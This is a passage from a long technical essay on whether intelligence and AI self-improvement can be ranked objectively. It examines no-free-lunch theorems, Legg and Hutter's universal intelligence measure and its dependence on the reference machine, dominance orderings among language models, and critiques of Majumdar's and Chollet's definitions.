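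Yudkowsky answers this in the same reply with a series of rules for predicting coin flips. The first always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. The second is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from the assumption that every bias of the coin is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

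(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. After a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well as the fixed guess on the 73% coin, and it can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on 1/3 and does not capture the pattern. The third predictor is a human, who does notice the pattern. The fourth is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can run exactly. It covers every pattern that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

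Each predictor copes with a wider range of sequences than the one before, and usually gives up little to do so. Ten flips are enough to see the trade. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and someone who always says 50-50 gives each of them a probability of 1/1,024. Laplace's rule gives ten heads in a row a probability of

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

which is 93 times as much. It pays for this by giving each sequence with five heads and five tails a probability of only 1/2,772, which is 2.7 times too little for a fair coin. Across all 1,024 sequences the probabilities add up to 1 for both predictors, so on average they tie, just as the theorem would suggest. Laplace's rule actually does worse on 912 of the sequences. It does better on the 112 in which at least eight flips come out the same way, and those turn up often if many of the coins in the world are heavily biased.

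The ladder is therefore a good answer to the claim that generality is meaningless. It doesn't show that a higher predictor is better on every problem, since the fixed guess is still the best predictor for its own coin. Yudkowsky also calls the ordering informal, and he chose predictors whose abilities are more or less nested. Two predictors that each spotted patterns the other missed would have no obvious order, and successive versions of a self-improving system might be like that.

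### LeCun and Hassabis

The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 was partly about the same theorem. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion", LeCun said on a podcast, according to The Decoder. He gave the example of chess, saying humans "suck" at it because they lack the memory to explore enough possible moves. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes an earlier talk in which he said we seem general to ourselves because we can't imagine the problems we leave out.

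Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect", but he accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. He still thought brains were "extremely general", because he regarded human brains and AI foundation models as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

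Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, set out his side more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny confusing general with universal intelligence, and say that humans have neither in Hassabis's sense. Much like Kelly, they reply to the argument from Turing machines that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. But they also say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and general capability requires no more than that. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether such a range should be called "general".

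Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task. They then restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to one that concentrates on a few. The energy argument is different, because the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited. It is also weaker when tasks have something in common, since learning to read, for example, helps with many others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can hurt when they compete.

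The neuroscientist Erik Hoel had made a similar argument in a 2017 essay, later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He admitted that the theorem ignores how likely different problems are, and proposed replacing it with a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting to one thing handicaps a system at another. He compared a superintelligence to an organism that outdoes deep-sea bacteria at surviving heat and orcas at hunting, and wrote that such an organism could be defined but not built. A reader replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem, and may still have plenty of room to improve. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI agents now do very well across multiple tasks, though he stands by the principle.

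Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI systems to surpass people through self-play and evolutionary search, and propose judging a system by how fast it learns new tasks. By that measure a system could improve itself, and one improvement might well help with the next. They count only tasks that have "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones, but they leave others to define utility. So their measure, too, needs someone to decide which tasks count and how much.

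## Weighting environments by their simplicity

Legg and Hutter tried to make that decision without relying on anyone's idea of what is useful. Their 2007 measure, universal intelligence, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. It is the best-known attempt to put all agents on a single scale. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues still use it to explain what they mean by superintelligence, though they say they don't apply it literally.

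### The formula

Informally, intelligence here means an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For a policy p, the formal version is

Υ(p) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(p, e)

where the sum runs over all computable environments e. V(p, e) is the policy's score in e, as before. K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates e, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

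An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of every observation and reward, given what has happened so far. Legg and Hutter exclude noncomputable environments partly because most of them would be infinitely complex and give an agent little to learn. They don't think this is a serious restriction, since no law in standard physics violates it.

An agent's score depends on how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a general rule for weighting early and late rewards by counting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time.

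There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose to weight them by simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Unequal weights also avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, because a shuffled map of hills usually needs a much longer program than the original, so the two don't count equally.

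The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays one fairly complex game superbly and can do nothing else, so its total is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, gets a higher total because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter can't say how well a human would do, since much of the brain is specialised for signals from human senses. The measure also leaves out efficiency, so a system that rewrites itself to choose the same actions with half the computing has the same universal intelligence as before.

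### Why nobody can compute it

Finding a program that simulates e gives only an upper limit on K(e), because a shorter program might also simulate it. Running all the shorter programs wouldn't settle the question, since some of them never stop and no general method can tell which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* is an attempt to find a practical substitute for the measure, which is computable only in the limit. Legg and Hutter had suggested sampling environments at random and replacing K with a computable quantity that also counts a program's running time.

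This is a serious drawback in a test but not in a definition. Legg and Hutter compare Υ to randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely even though no finite set of checks can prove that an infinite sequence is random. Similarly, one agent can have a higher Υ than another even if nobody can verify it.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest score. It starts with the weights 2^(−K(e)) as its beliefs about which environment it is in, revises them as observations arrive, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary programs can get as close to its score as one likes by storing its actions for the first k rounds in an enormous table.

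Since no program reaches the top score but programs can get arbitrarily close to it, there is always a better program than the one we have. An endless series of improvements is therefore logically consistent, even with the weights fixed. The gains must eventually become tiny because the score can't exceed 1. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way for a system to find its next version.

### The reference machine

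K(e) also depends on which computer runs the programs. This computer, the *reference machine*, has to be universal, meaning it can run any other computer's programs once it has an interpreter for them. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching from the other computer to the reference machine makes the shortest program for an environment at most c bits longer, however complex the environment is. Because of this result, called the *invariance theorem*, Legg and Hutter describe K as nearly independent of the reference machine.

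But two bits can be enough to reverse a comparison. In the earlier example, agent A scored 0.9 and 0.2 on two tasks, and its rewritten version B scored 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose that these are the only environments, and that their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Then

A's total = 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119

B's total = 0.6/8 + 0.7/32 ≈ 0.097

On another machine, the lengths might be 5 and 3. Then

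A's total = 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 ≈ 0.053

B's total = 0.6/32 + 0.7/8 ≈ 0.106

The rewrite lowered the score under the first machine and doubled it under the second. A ranks higher if the first task's program is at least one bit shorter than the second's. Otherwise, B ranks higher.

An agent with a big enough lead over another will still be ahead after a change of machine. Let G be the weighted total of everything the first agent gains over the second, and L the weighted total of everything it loses. If interpreters in both directions are at most c bits long, the change can shrink G by a factor of at most 2^c and enlarge L by at most the same factor. The first agent is therefore sure to stay ahead if G is more than 2^(2c) times L. With two-bit interpreters, G would have to be more than 16 times L, and for A's lead on the first machine it is only 2.4 times L. Real interpreters are far longer. Even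 if they were just 100 bits long, G would have to be about 10⁶⁰ times L, so in practice L would have to be almost zero.

Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, although they also list "objective" among the measure's virtues. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

Theorists have mostly accepted this dependence. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works well for predicting sequences, as Solomonoff induction does. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that two machines can still yield different predictions, but Leike and Hutter point out that for any deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. A predictor can correct its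 mistakes because it sees them, but an agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently, so a bad starting assumption can last forever.

### How bad the choice can be

Leike and Hutter use a slightly larger class of environments than the 2007 paper, with probabilities that a program need only approximate from below. A *universal weighting* gives every environment in the class some positive weight, and choosing a reference machine fixes one. They prove the following for every ε > 0, however small:

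- For any AIXI, there is a universal weighting by which it scores at most ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a universal weighting by which it scores within ε of the best possible.
- For any universal weighting, there is another whose AIXI scores within ε of the worst possible by the first.

The first proof puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment whose rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If the agent starts with the same action as AIXI, the environment never gives any reward. If it starts with any other action, it gets the full reward forever. AIXI therefore scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

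The other two results use what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The prior gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. Doing nothing is then almost the most intelligent policy. An AIXI that starts with this prior will also do nothing, unless it expects very little reward from that policy. It never discovers its error, because while it follows the policy it sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, such an AIXI could get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.

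Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". (Hutter is an author of both papers.) That is fair if it means that the measure depends on a choice of universal machine that mathematics doesn't settle. Once that choice is made, though, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The theorems also concern machines constructed to cause problems, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. They show that for any given program, some universal machine gives it a high score, but not how often two ordinary machines would rank two ordinary agents differently.

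### No agent is at least as good everywhere

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in any set of environments that contains all the computable ones. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from other policies in such a set, and dominance can't replace weights as a way to rank them.

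Suppose someone claims that a new version of a system dominates the old one. Unless the two always behave identically, there is a first point where they choose differently after seeing and doing the same things. Say they agree for two rounds, and in the third the old version goes left and the new one goes right. We can write an environment that reproduces the first two rounds, then gives the full reward forever to an agent that goes left and nothing to one that goes right. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the old version scores 0.25 more. So the new version doesn't dominate the old one, and the same construction shows that no policy dominates another that behaves differently. The environment needs to store only a short history and one action, so it is always computable, even when the old version isn't.

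Legg and Hutter had already described such a case. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and an intelligent player soon says "Yes" every time. But in the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says "Yes". A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter would still call the first player more intelligent, because environments where a reliable pattern continues are mostly simpler than those where it suddenly breaks.

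Yampolskiy's remark that no change is strictly an improvement is exactly right when all computable environments are considered, because the theorem shows that any rewrite that changes how a system behaves makes it worse in at least one of them. Whatever the weights, then, no such rewrite can make a system do at least as well in every environment, which rules out universal self-improvement in that sense. The old and new versions can still be ranked by their total scores under any given reference machine, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems make them tie.

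### Looking for a natural machine

The obvious way to remove the dependence on the choice of reference machine is to find one that everyone has reason to use. Machines that are hard to emulate seem unnatural, so Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, studied a process in which universal computers emulate one another at random, to find how often each would turn up in the long run. He proved that the process has no stable long-run distribution over all computers. He also argued that the reason for this suggests every other attempt to remove the dependence must fail too, although restricting the set of computers may reduce it.

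Averaging over the machines doesn't help either, because the weights on them must also be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a weighted mixture of all universal machines' predictions belongs to the same class that one gets by choosing a single machine.

One could instead accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some familiar computer. Leike and Hutter object that somebody must still choose the familiar computer. Their figures also show that this rule would admit dogmatic machines that enforce the simplest policies, such as doing nothing. A dogmatic machine that enforces its policy until expected reward falls to 0.001 needs an interpreter of only about 10 bits to run the ordinary machine. The interpreter in the other direction is also short when the policy is simple, because its length depends largely on how complicated the policy is.

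Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the reference machine by convention. People would settle on a "Schelling point", an option prominent enough that everyone expects others to pick it, in this case a minimal machine on which the interpreters they care about are short. Such a convention, like the one that established the metre, would make claims about improvement definite and comparable, but it wouldn't show that a higher score matters. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead takes the environment that runs the agent as the reference machine. There is a reason for this choice, so it depends less on convention, but the measure then changes from one world to another, much as critics of universal measures would expect.

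Using simplicity to set the weights also needs a justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. *Solomonoff induction* raises a related doubt about prediction. It argues that the distinctive virtue of universal methods is their reliability on every computable sequence, and that it is unclear what their apparent preference for simplicity contributes. If so, simplicity is a convenient way to weight every environment, but it gives only a weak reason to care about one weighted total more than another.

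### Fewer environments, or more time

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that the set of all computable tasks may be too broad for measuring intelligence. They suggest focusing on tasks of current and future human interest, by excluding other tasks or giving them less weight. Excluding the other tasks would remove many of AIXI's guarantees. A smaller set can make dominance possible again only if it leaves out the environments that Leike and Hutter use to argue against it. Many restricted sets would still include those environments, because each has a finite number of states and is therefore simple.

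They are so harmful because a single wrong move is permanent. Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments where this can't happen, because the agent sees the full state and can always get back to any state. In that class, an agent that plans as AIXI does and looks further and further ahead ends up performing as well as possible, even from a bad prior. So part of the trouble with reference machines comes from including environments where mistakes can be irreversible, as some are in our own world.

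Another repair is to keep all the environments but judge an agent only by its long-run performance. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, which adds extra exploration to AIXI's planning. In every computable environment, and with any reference machine, the gap between the reward BayesExp can expect and the most it could expect from its current position, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. AIXI lacks this property. But BayesExp must try actions even when its evidence indicates that they are probably very damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer affect its reward, because any action is then as good as the best one available.

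This standard is nearly useless for tracking self-improvement. An agent that used BayesExp from the start would pass, but so would one that blundered for its first million rounds and then switched to BayesExp. To compare successive versions of a system, we need a measure that can tell those two agents apart.

### Agents inside their environments

In all these definitions, the agent is separate from its environment. It can compute without limit, and nothing can damage its code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in stages. They begin with a policy that has limited time and memory and outputs both an action and the policy to use next, so it can choose to modify itself. They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can alter them. Finally, they have the environment compute the agent, so how much the agent can think depends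 on the physics of its world.

The resulting measure is simpler than Legg and Hutter's. If h is the history so far, x is the next state of the agent's part of the world, and hx is the history with x added, then

V(h) = Σ ρ(x | h) × [γ × u(hx) + V(hx)]

ρ gives the probability of each next state, u measures how good the history is, and γ sets how much the present step counts. The best agent is the starting program, up to a fixed length, that leads to the highest V. Programmers choose the starting program, and the world determines everything afterwards, including any rewriting of the program. Orseau and Ring give the example of a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The patch scores 1 for every step that a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch has to avoid them.

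This measure depends on the environment about as much as a measure can, and it still ranks starting programs. Chollet's complaint about brains in jars doesn't apply to it. The ranking is still relative to the choice of ρ, u and γ. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Depending on ρ is partly progress, because what the universe is like is a question of fact, though the choice of u is not. But where people don't know the facts, Orseau and Ring would use a universal weighting, which again depends on the choice of reference machine.

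Their approach also strengthens the argument against dominance. An environment that can read an agent's code can give no reward to one particular program and the full reward to every other. So even a rewrite that makes a system faster without changing its actions does worse than the original in some environment.

Another difficulty is that AIXI considers only environments that are computable in the sense above. AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses this problem with a theory that, according to Genewein and colleagues, allows for environments containing other universal agents. That matters for any system that might meet its own copies or successors.

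### Bennett's objection

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the trouble lies in treating intelligence as a property of software. Bennett (2023) calls this "computational dualism", because it separates software from hardware much as Descartes separated mind from body. Bennett's *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) puts the argument in terms of three functions. The software is f₁, the hardware f₂ turns it into behaviour, and the environment f₃ determines whether that behaviour succeeds. Success is therefore f₃(f₂(f₁)), which nobody can work out from f₁ alone.

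Suppose one interpreter turns the program 1 into a step left and the program 0 into a step right, while a second interpreter does the reverse. If the environment rewards a step left, only 1 succeeds with the first interpreter and only 0 succeeds with the second. Which program is better therefore depends on the interpreter that runs it.

Legg and Hutter partly answer Bennett's objection because their formula scores policies instead of source code. In Bennett's terms, they score f₂(f₁), which already includes the interpreter's effect. But they need a second interpreter, the reference machine, to weight the environments. Bennett's objection still applies to that machine, in agreement with Leike and Hutter's theorems.

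Bennett claims that describing software, hardware and environment together allows objective statements about intelligence, including upper limits on it. He takes intelligence to be the ability to generalise and adapt. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), he argues that simplicity is a property of form and generalisation a property of function, so one does not guarantee the other. This is a good criticism of weighting by program length. However, his own upper limit assumes that tasks are uniformly distributed and that a vocabulary for describing them is already given. A critic could raise the same question about that vocabulary as Bennett raises about the reference machine.

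Genewein and colleagues report the usual view that the choice of reference machine is irrelevant in the limit, but say that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They tentatively suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. The data would then largely fill the role that the reference machine has in theory, though somebody would have to decide which sources are interesting.

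### A chain of successors

In an earlier example, the five versions steadily got worse on one task, falling from 0.60 to 0.40, while improving on two others. Suppose the two tasks that improved have 3-bit programs on one reference machine and the task that declined has a 5-bit program, and that these lengths are swapped on another.

| Version | Total with lengths 3, 3, 5 | Total with lengths 5, 5, 3 |
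|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.164 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.092 |

The system improves at every step when measured with the first machine, and gets worse at every step when measured with the second. The same can happen with longer chains of versions. As long as the versions all behave differently, someone can write an environment that gives each version less reward than the one before, then choose a machine on which that environment has a short program and all other environments have very long ones.

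Each column is still a definite ranking, because its weights are stated. People who prefer different machines can also agree on claims that cover many of them. For example, version 4 ranks above version 0 on every machine where the first two tasks have programs of equal length and the third task's program is less than two bits shorter than theirs.

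## Comparing agents over a limited range of environments

Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates a different one across the set of all computable environments. Over a smaller set, one policy can dominate another, and that comparison doesn't depend on how the environments are weighted. However, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a mathematical study of how to compare agents, proves that no single deterministic environment is a good measure of intelligence by itself. It also finds that comparisons gain structure as one restricts the set of environments.

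### Four agents and two tasks

In the earlier example, agents A and B swapped ranks when the first task carried 62.5% of the weight. The comparison below adds two more agents.

| Agent | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.60 |

C scores higher than A and B on both tasks, so it dominates them, and its weighted average is higher whatever the weights. If A rewrites itself into C, people can agree that it has improved on these tasks even if they disagree about which task matters more. Conversely, an agent that ranks higher under every weighting must score higher on each task, because one possible weighting puts all the weight on that task.

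D is a harder case. It is slightly worse than A at the first task and much better at the second. If the first task has a share w of the weight, D's lead over A is

0.4(1 − w) − 0.05w = 0.4 − 0.45w

which stays positive until w reaches 8/9, or about 89%. D's lead over B is 0.35w − 0.1, which is positive once w is above 2/7, or about 29%. So D ranks above both A and B for anyone who gives the first task between 29% and 89% of the weight. Someone who uses the system only for the first task would still lose by switching from A to D.

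In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, Hutter writes that a large gain in many environments may be desirable even if it comes with a small loss in a few others. He calls such a trade a "balanced" improvement. Most real upgrades are probably more like D than C.

Dominance is what mathematicians call a *partial order*. If agent A dominates agent B and B dominates agent C, then C cannot dominate A, but in some pairs neither agent dominates the other. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for choosing a language model for a particular application, proves that dominance is a partial order and that any finite group of models contains at least one that no other model dominates.

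A and B are unranked rather than equally good. If they were equally good, any agent better than A would also be better than B. But a slightly improved version of A that scored 0.92 and 0.25 would dominate A and still be unranked against B.

Some critics of general intelligence accept this much. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that tests measure an agent's performance on a particular task in a particular context. It allows that one agent in its context can be better than another at a given task, or better on average under uniform weights, but denies that a single ranking follows for all agents, contexts and tasks. Dominance doesn't provide such a ranking, so the argument is not an objection to dominance.

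### Dominance among language models

A partial order would be of little use if dominance almost never happened. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, looked for dominance in votes by people who had compared two anonymous answers and picked the better one. They calculated each model's average win rate against the others for each kind of task, and ruled a model out only if a single rival had a higher average win rate on every kind of task. This is slightly stricter than ordinary dominance, which allows ties on some tasks. They chose the stricter rule because someone who cares only about a tied task has no reason to reject either model.

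In the largest dataset, with 35 models and five kinds of task, 32 models were each worse than some single rival at every kind of task. If the five win rates had been unrelated to one another, we would expect 13 or 14 such models. The same was true of three of the eight models in a dataset about search, with nine kinds of task, and nine of the twelve in a dataset about images, with eight. It is therefore fairly common for one model to be worse than another at everything tested, at least when there are so few kinds of task.

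Agents that perform similarly are harder to rank. *CoEval* (2026) tested six models in four domains, and three models came first in at least one. The model with the best pooled ranking came first only in legal analysis. GPT-4o mini came first in two domains and as low as fifth in another, so the same switch to or from it could help a clinic and hurt a maths tutor.

Measured scores are also uncertain, and a lead of 0.01 may be luck. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) offers a statistical test of whether one classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, dominates another across several criteria and datasets. A simpler remedy is to treat nearly equal scores as tied, but *Beyond Leaderboards* points out that two scores can each tie with a third without tying with each other. If differences of up to 0.02 count as ties, then 0.50 ties with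 0.48 and 0.48 ties with 0.46, but 0.50 doesn't tie with 0.46. A system that ignored losses of up to 0.02 when judging its own rewrites could lose 0.2 on a task in ten rewrites.

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to count how many measures favour each model. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Arrow* that this can rank models in a circle. They compared language models on accuracy, speed and brevity using formal-logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. When they searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures, they found circles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. A system that accepted every rewrite that raised most of its measures could therefore accept three rewrites and end up where it started. This can't happen if the system judges rewrites by dominance or by a fixed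 weighting.

Ranking models by their average rank avoids circles, but adding a model can change the order of two others. In one history test, adding a sixteenth model, Llama-2, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus, although neither had changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. These include that no single measure always decides the result, and that the order of two options depends only on how each measure ranks those two.

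There are two ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. First, real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Circles disappear, for instance, when the models can be ordered so that each measure's scores peak at one point and fall steadily on either side. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they examined. Second, the theorem applies only to rules that use rankings and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. A weighted average of scores uses those gaps, so it avoids the problem, provided that a difference of 0.1 means something comparable on each task.

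### How much a change of weights can matter

Suppose people have agreed on rough weights and want to know whether a claim of improvement would still hold if the weights were somewhat different. This depends on the size of the improvement and on how much the weights change. A standard measure of that change is the *total variation distance*, the smallest amount of weight that has to be moved between tasks to turn one weighting into the other. If the first task's share rises from 50% to 60% and the second task's share falls to match, the distance is 0.1.

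Call this distance h. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a new version's gain on any task lies between −1 and 1. The weight that leaves some tasks takes away an average gain of at most h, and where it arrives it adds a loss of at most h. So

average gain after the shift ≥ average gain before the shift − 2h

By the same argument, the average gain can't rise by more than 2h either. An improvement with an average gain above 2h therefore remains an improvement after any shift of size h, whichever tasks gain weight.

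At equal weights D leads A by 0.175, so its lead survives any shift smaller than 0.0875. This bound is cautious, because D would lose the full 2h only if it got the top score on one task where A got the bottom score, and the reverse on another. When the gains on individual tasks are known, h times the difference between the largest and smallest gains can replace 2h. D's gains over A are 0.4 and −0.05, which differ by 0.45, so its lead survives any shift below 0.175/0.45, or about 0.39. Adding that to the first task's 50% weight gives 8/9 again.

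The 2h bound also covers tasks that nobody thought to include. If someone adds a third task with 5% of the weight and scales the other two down, the weights shift by 0.05. Even if A is perfect at the new task and D scores zero, D still leads by 0.95 × 0.175 − 0.05, or about 0.116. The same task would stop C from dominating A. People who worry that they don't know all the components of intelligence therefore have a reason to state average gains with a margin, as well as to look for dominance.

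The bound is useless when the weights change a lot. In the earlier example with two reference machines, changing the machine cuts the first task's share of the weight from 80% to 20%, a shift of 0.6. Only an average gain above 1.2 would be certain to survive that shift, but no gain can exceed 1. The bound also assumes that the agents' scores on each task stay the same when the weights change, which may not hold in an environment that changes over time.

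### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar's paper on the relativity of AGI draws more pessimistic conclusions about the same kind of shift. It defines AGI by nine requirements, all relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that weights them, a performance measure and a resource budget. To meet the breadth requirement, for example, an agent must reach a pass mark on tasks that make up at least 1 − δ of the total weight, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

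The main theorem, which is correct, is that an agent can meet the definition under one distribution over tasks and fail it under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. For example, with a pass mark of 0.5, agent A passes if only the first task counts and fails if only the second does.

But it doesn't follow that every claim needs one particular distribution. Majumdar allows a claim to specify a class of distributions instead, and the class can be every weighting of a stated list of tasks. Another of the paper's theorems shows that, over a finite list, an agent's lowest possible average across all weightings is its lowest score on any single task. C's lowest score is 0.75, so "C averages at least 0.75 on these two tasks" is true under every weighting. The theorem thus gives the exact condition under which such claims are true,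 though Majumdar takes it to rule them out. The same reasoning applies to gains. C's smallest gain over A on either task is 0.05, so its average gain is at least 0.05 under every weighting, which is dominance again. The list has to be stated because, as Majumdar objects, adding one very hard task would lower the minimum.

A further theorem, about fragility, shows that a general agent can stop being general when the distribution shifts by more than δ. Majumdar takes any task that the agent fails, gives it a share η of the weight and scales the other tasks down. If η is larger than δ, the agent now fails on too much of the weight to have breadth. Majumdar adds that "arbitrarily small" shifts are enough, but that doesn't follow in general.

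Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 10% and the agent fails on tasks with 4% of the weight. A shift of size h can raise the weight of any group of tasks by at most h, so no shift of 0.06 or less can take the agent over the limit. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its breadth through an arbitrarily small shift. An appendix to the paper argues that a small shift can always put some extra weight on the failed tasks, but that weight may not be enough to cross the limit. Majumdar also says that greater scale doesn't remove this sensitivity. Scale can still reduce it. If a larger model fails on tasks with 1% of the weight instead of 4%, its margin grows from 0.06 to 0.09.

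The theorem on universal robustness has a similar gap. An agent is robust in Majumdar's sense if a permitted disturbance, such as rewording the question, lowers its performance by more than a set amount on at most a share δ of the tasks. According to the theorem, an agent isn't robust if a disturbance lowers performance that much on any set of tasks with positive weight, however small. If δ is 5% and a rewording ruins performance on 1% of the tasks, the agent is therefore robust by the definition but not by the theorem. The last step of the proof relies on 1 being no greater than 1 − δ, which is true only when δ is zero. The conclusion also holds if the failing set weighs more than δ, but then it only restates the definition.

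Majumdar also gives a bound on *transfer*, the help that learning some tasks gives with others. An agent adapts to n tasks drawn at random, and I stands for the amount of information that the adapted agent carries about that particular sample. The expected difference between its average score on the sample and its average over the whole distribution is then at most

√(2I/n)

If I is 2 and n is 400, the limit is 0.1. The formula limits how far test results can be off, but not how much an agent can learn. A smaller I brings the two averages closer together, which suggests that gains seen in testing are better evidence of real gains when I is small. Majumdar concludes the opposite, that when I is small, gains seen in testing can't certify real ones. A lemma in the appendix limits transfer by the information that earlier tasks carry about a new one. This information is zero when the tasks are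 independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the lemma would then rule out any transfer, even though transfer is one of the nine requirements.

The last theorem about distributions is that no finite sample of tasks can settle whether an agent qualifies when the distribution is unknown. The proof compares a distribution in which the agent never fails with one in which a single failed task has more than δ of the weight. But sampling separates these two easily. If δ is 10% and the failed task has 11% of the weight, a sample of 100 tasks misses it less than once in 100,000 tries. An evaluator would struggle to tell a failure rate of 9.9% from one of 10.1%, as with any pass mark, and the sensible response is to report the rate with its uncertainty. (Majumdar's theorem that an agent can't certify its own generality rests on limits of computation, so these objections don't touch it.)

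### Chollet's measure of learning

All these comparisons use an agent's scores without considering how the agent achieved them. In his 2019 paper, Chollet argued that this is a mistake. Developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, he wrote, so a high score may reveal little about intelligence. He instead defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. ARC Prize, the organisation behind his puzzle tests, still uses this definition.

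The scope is a stated list of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information that it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a task the system can't get directly from what it has practised. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × difficulty / (priors + experience)

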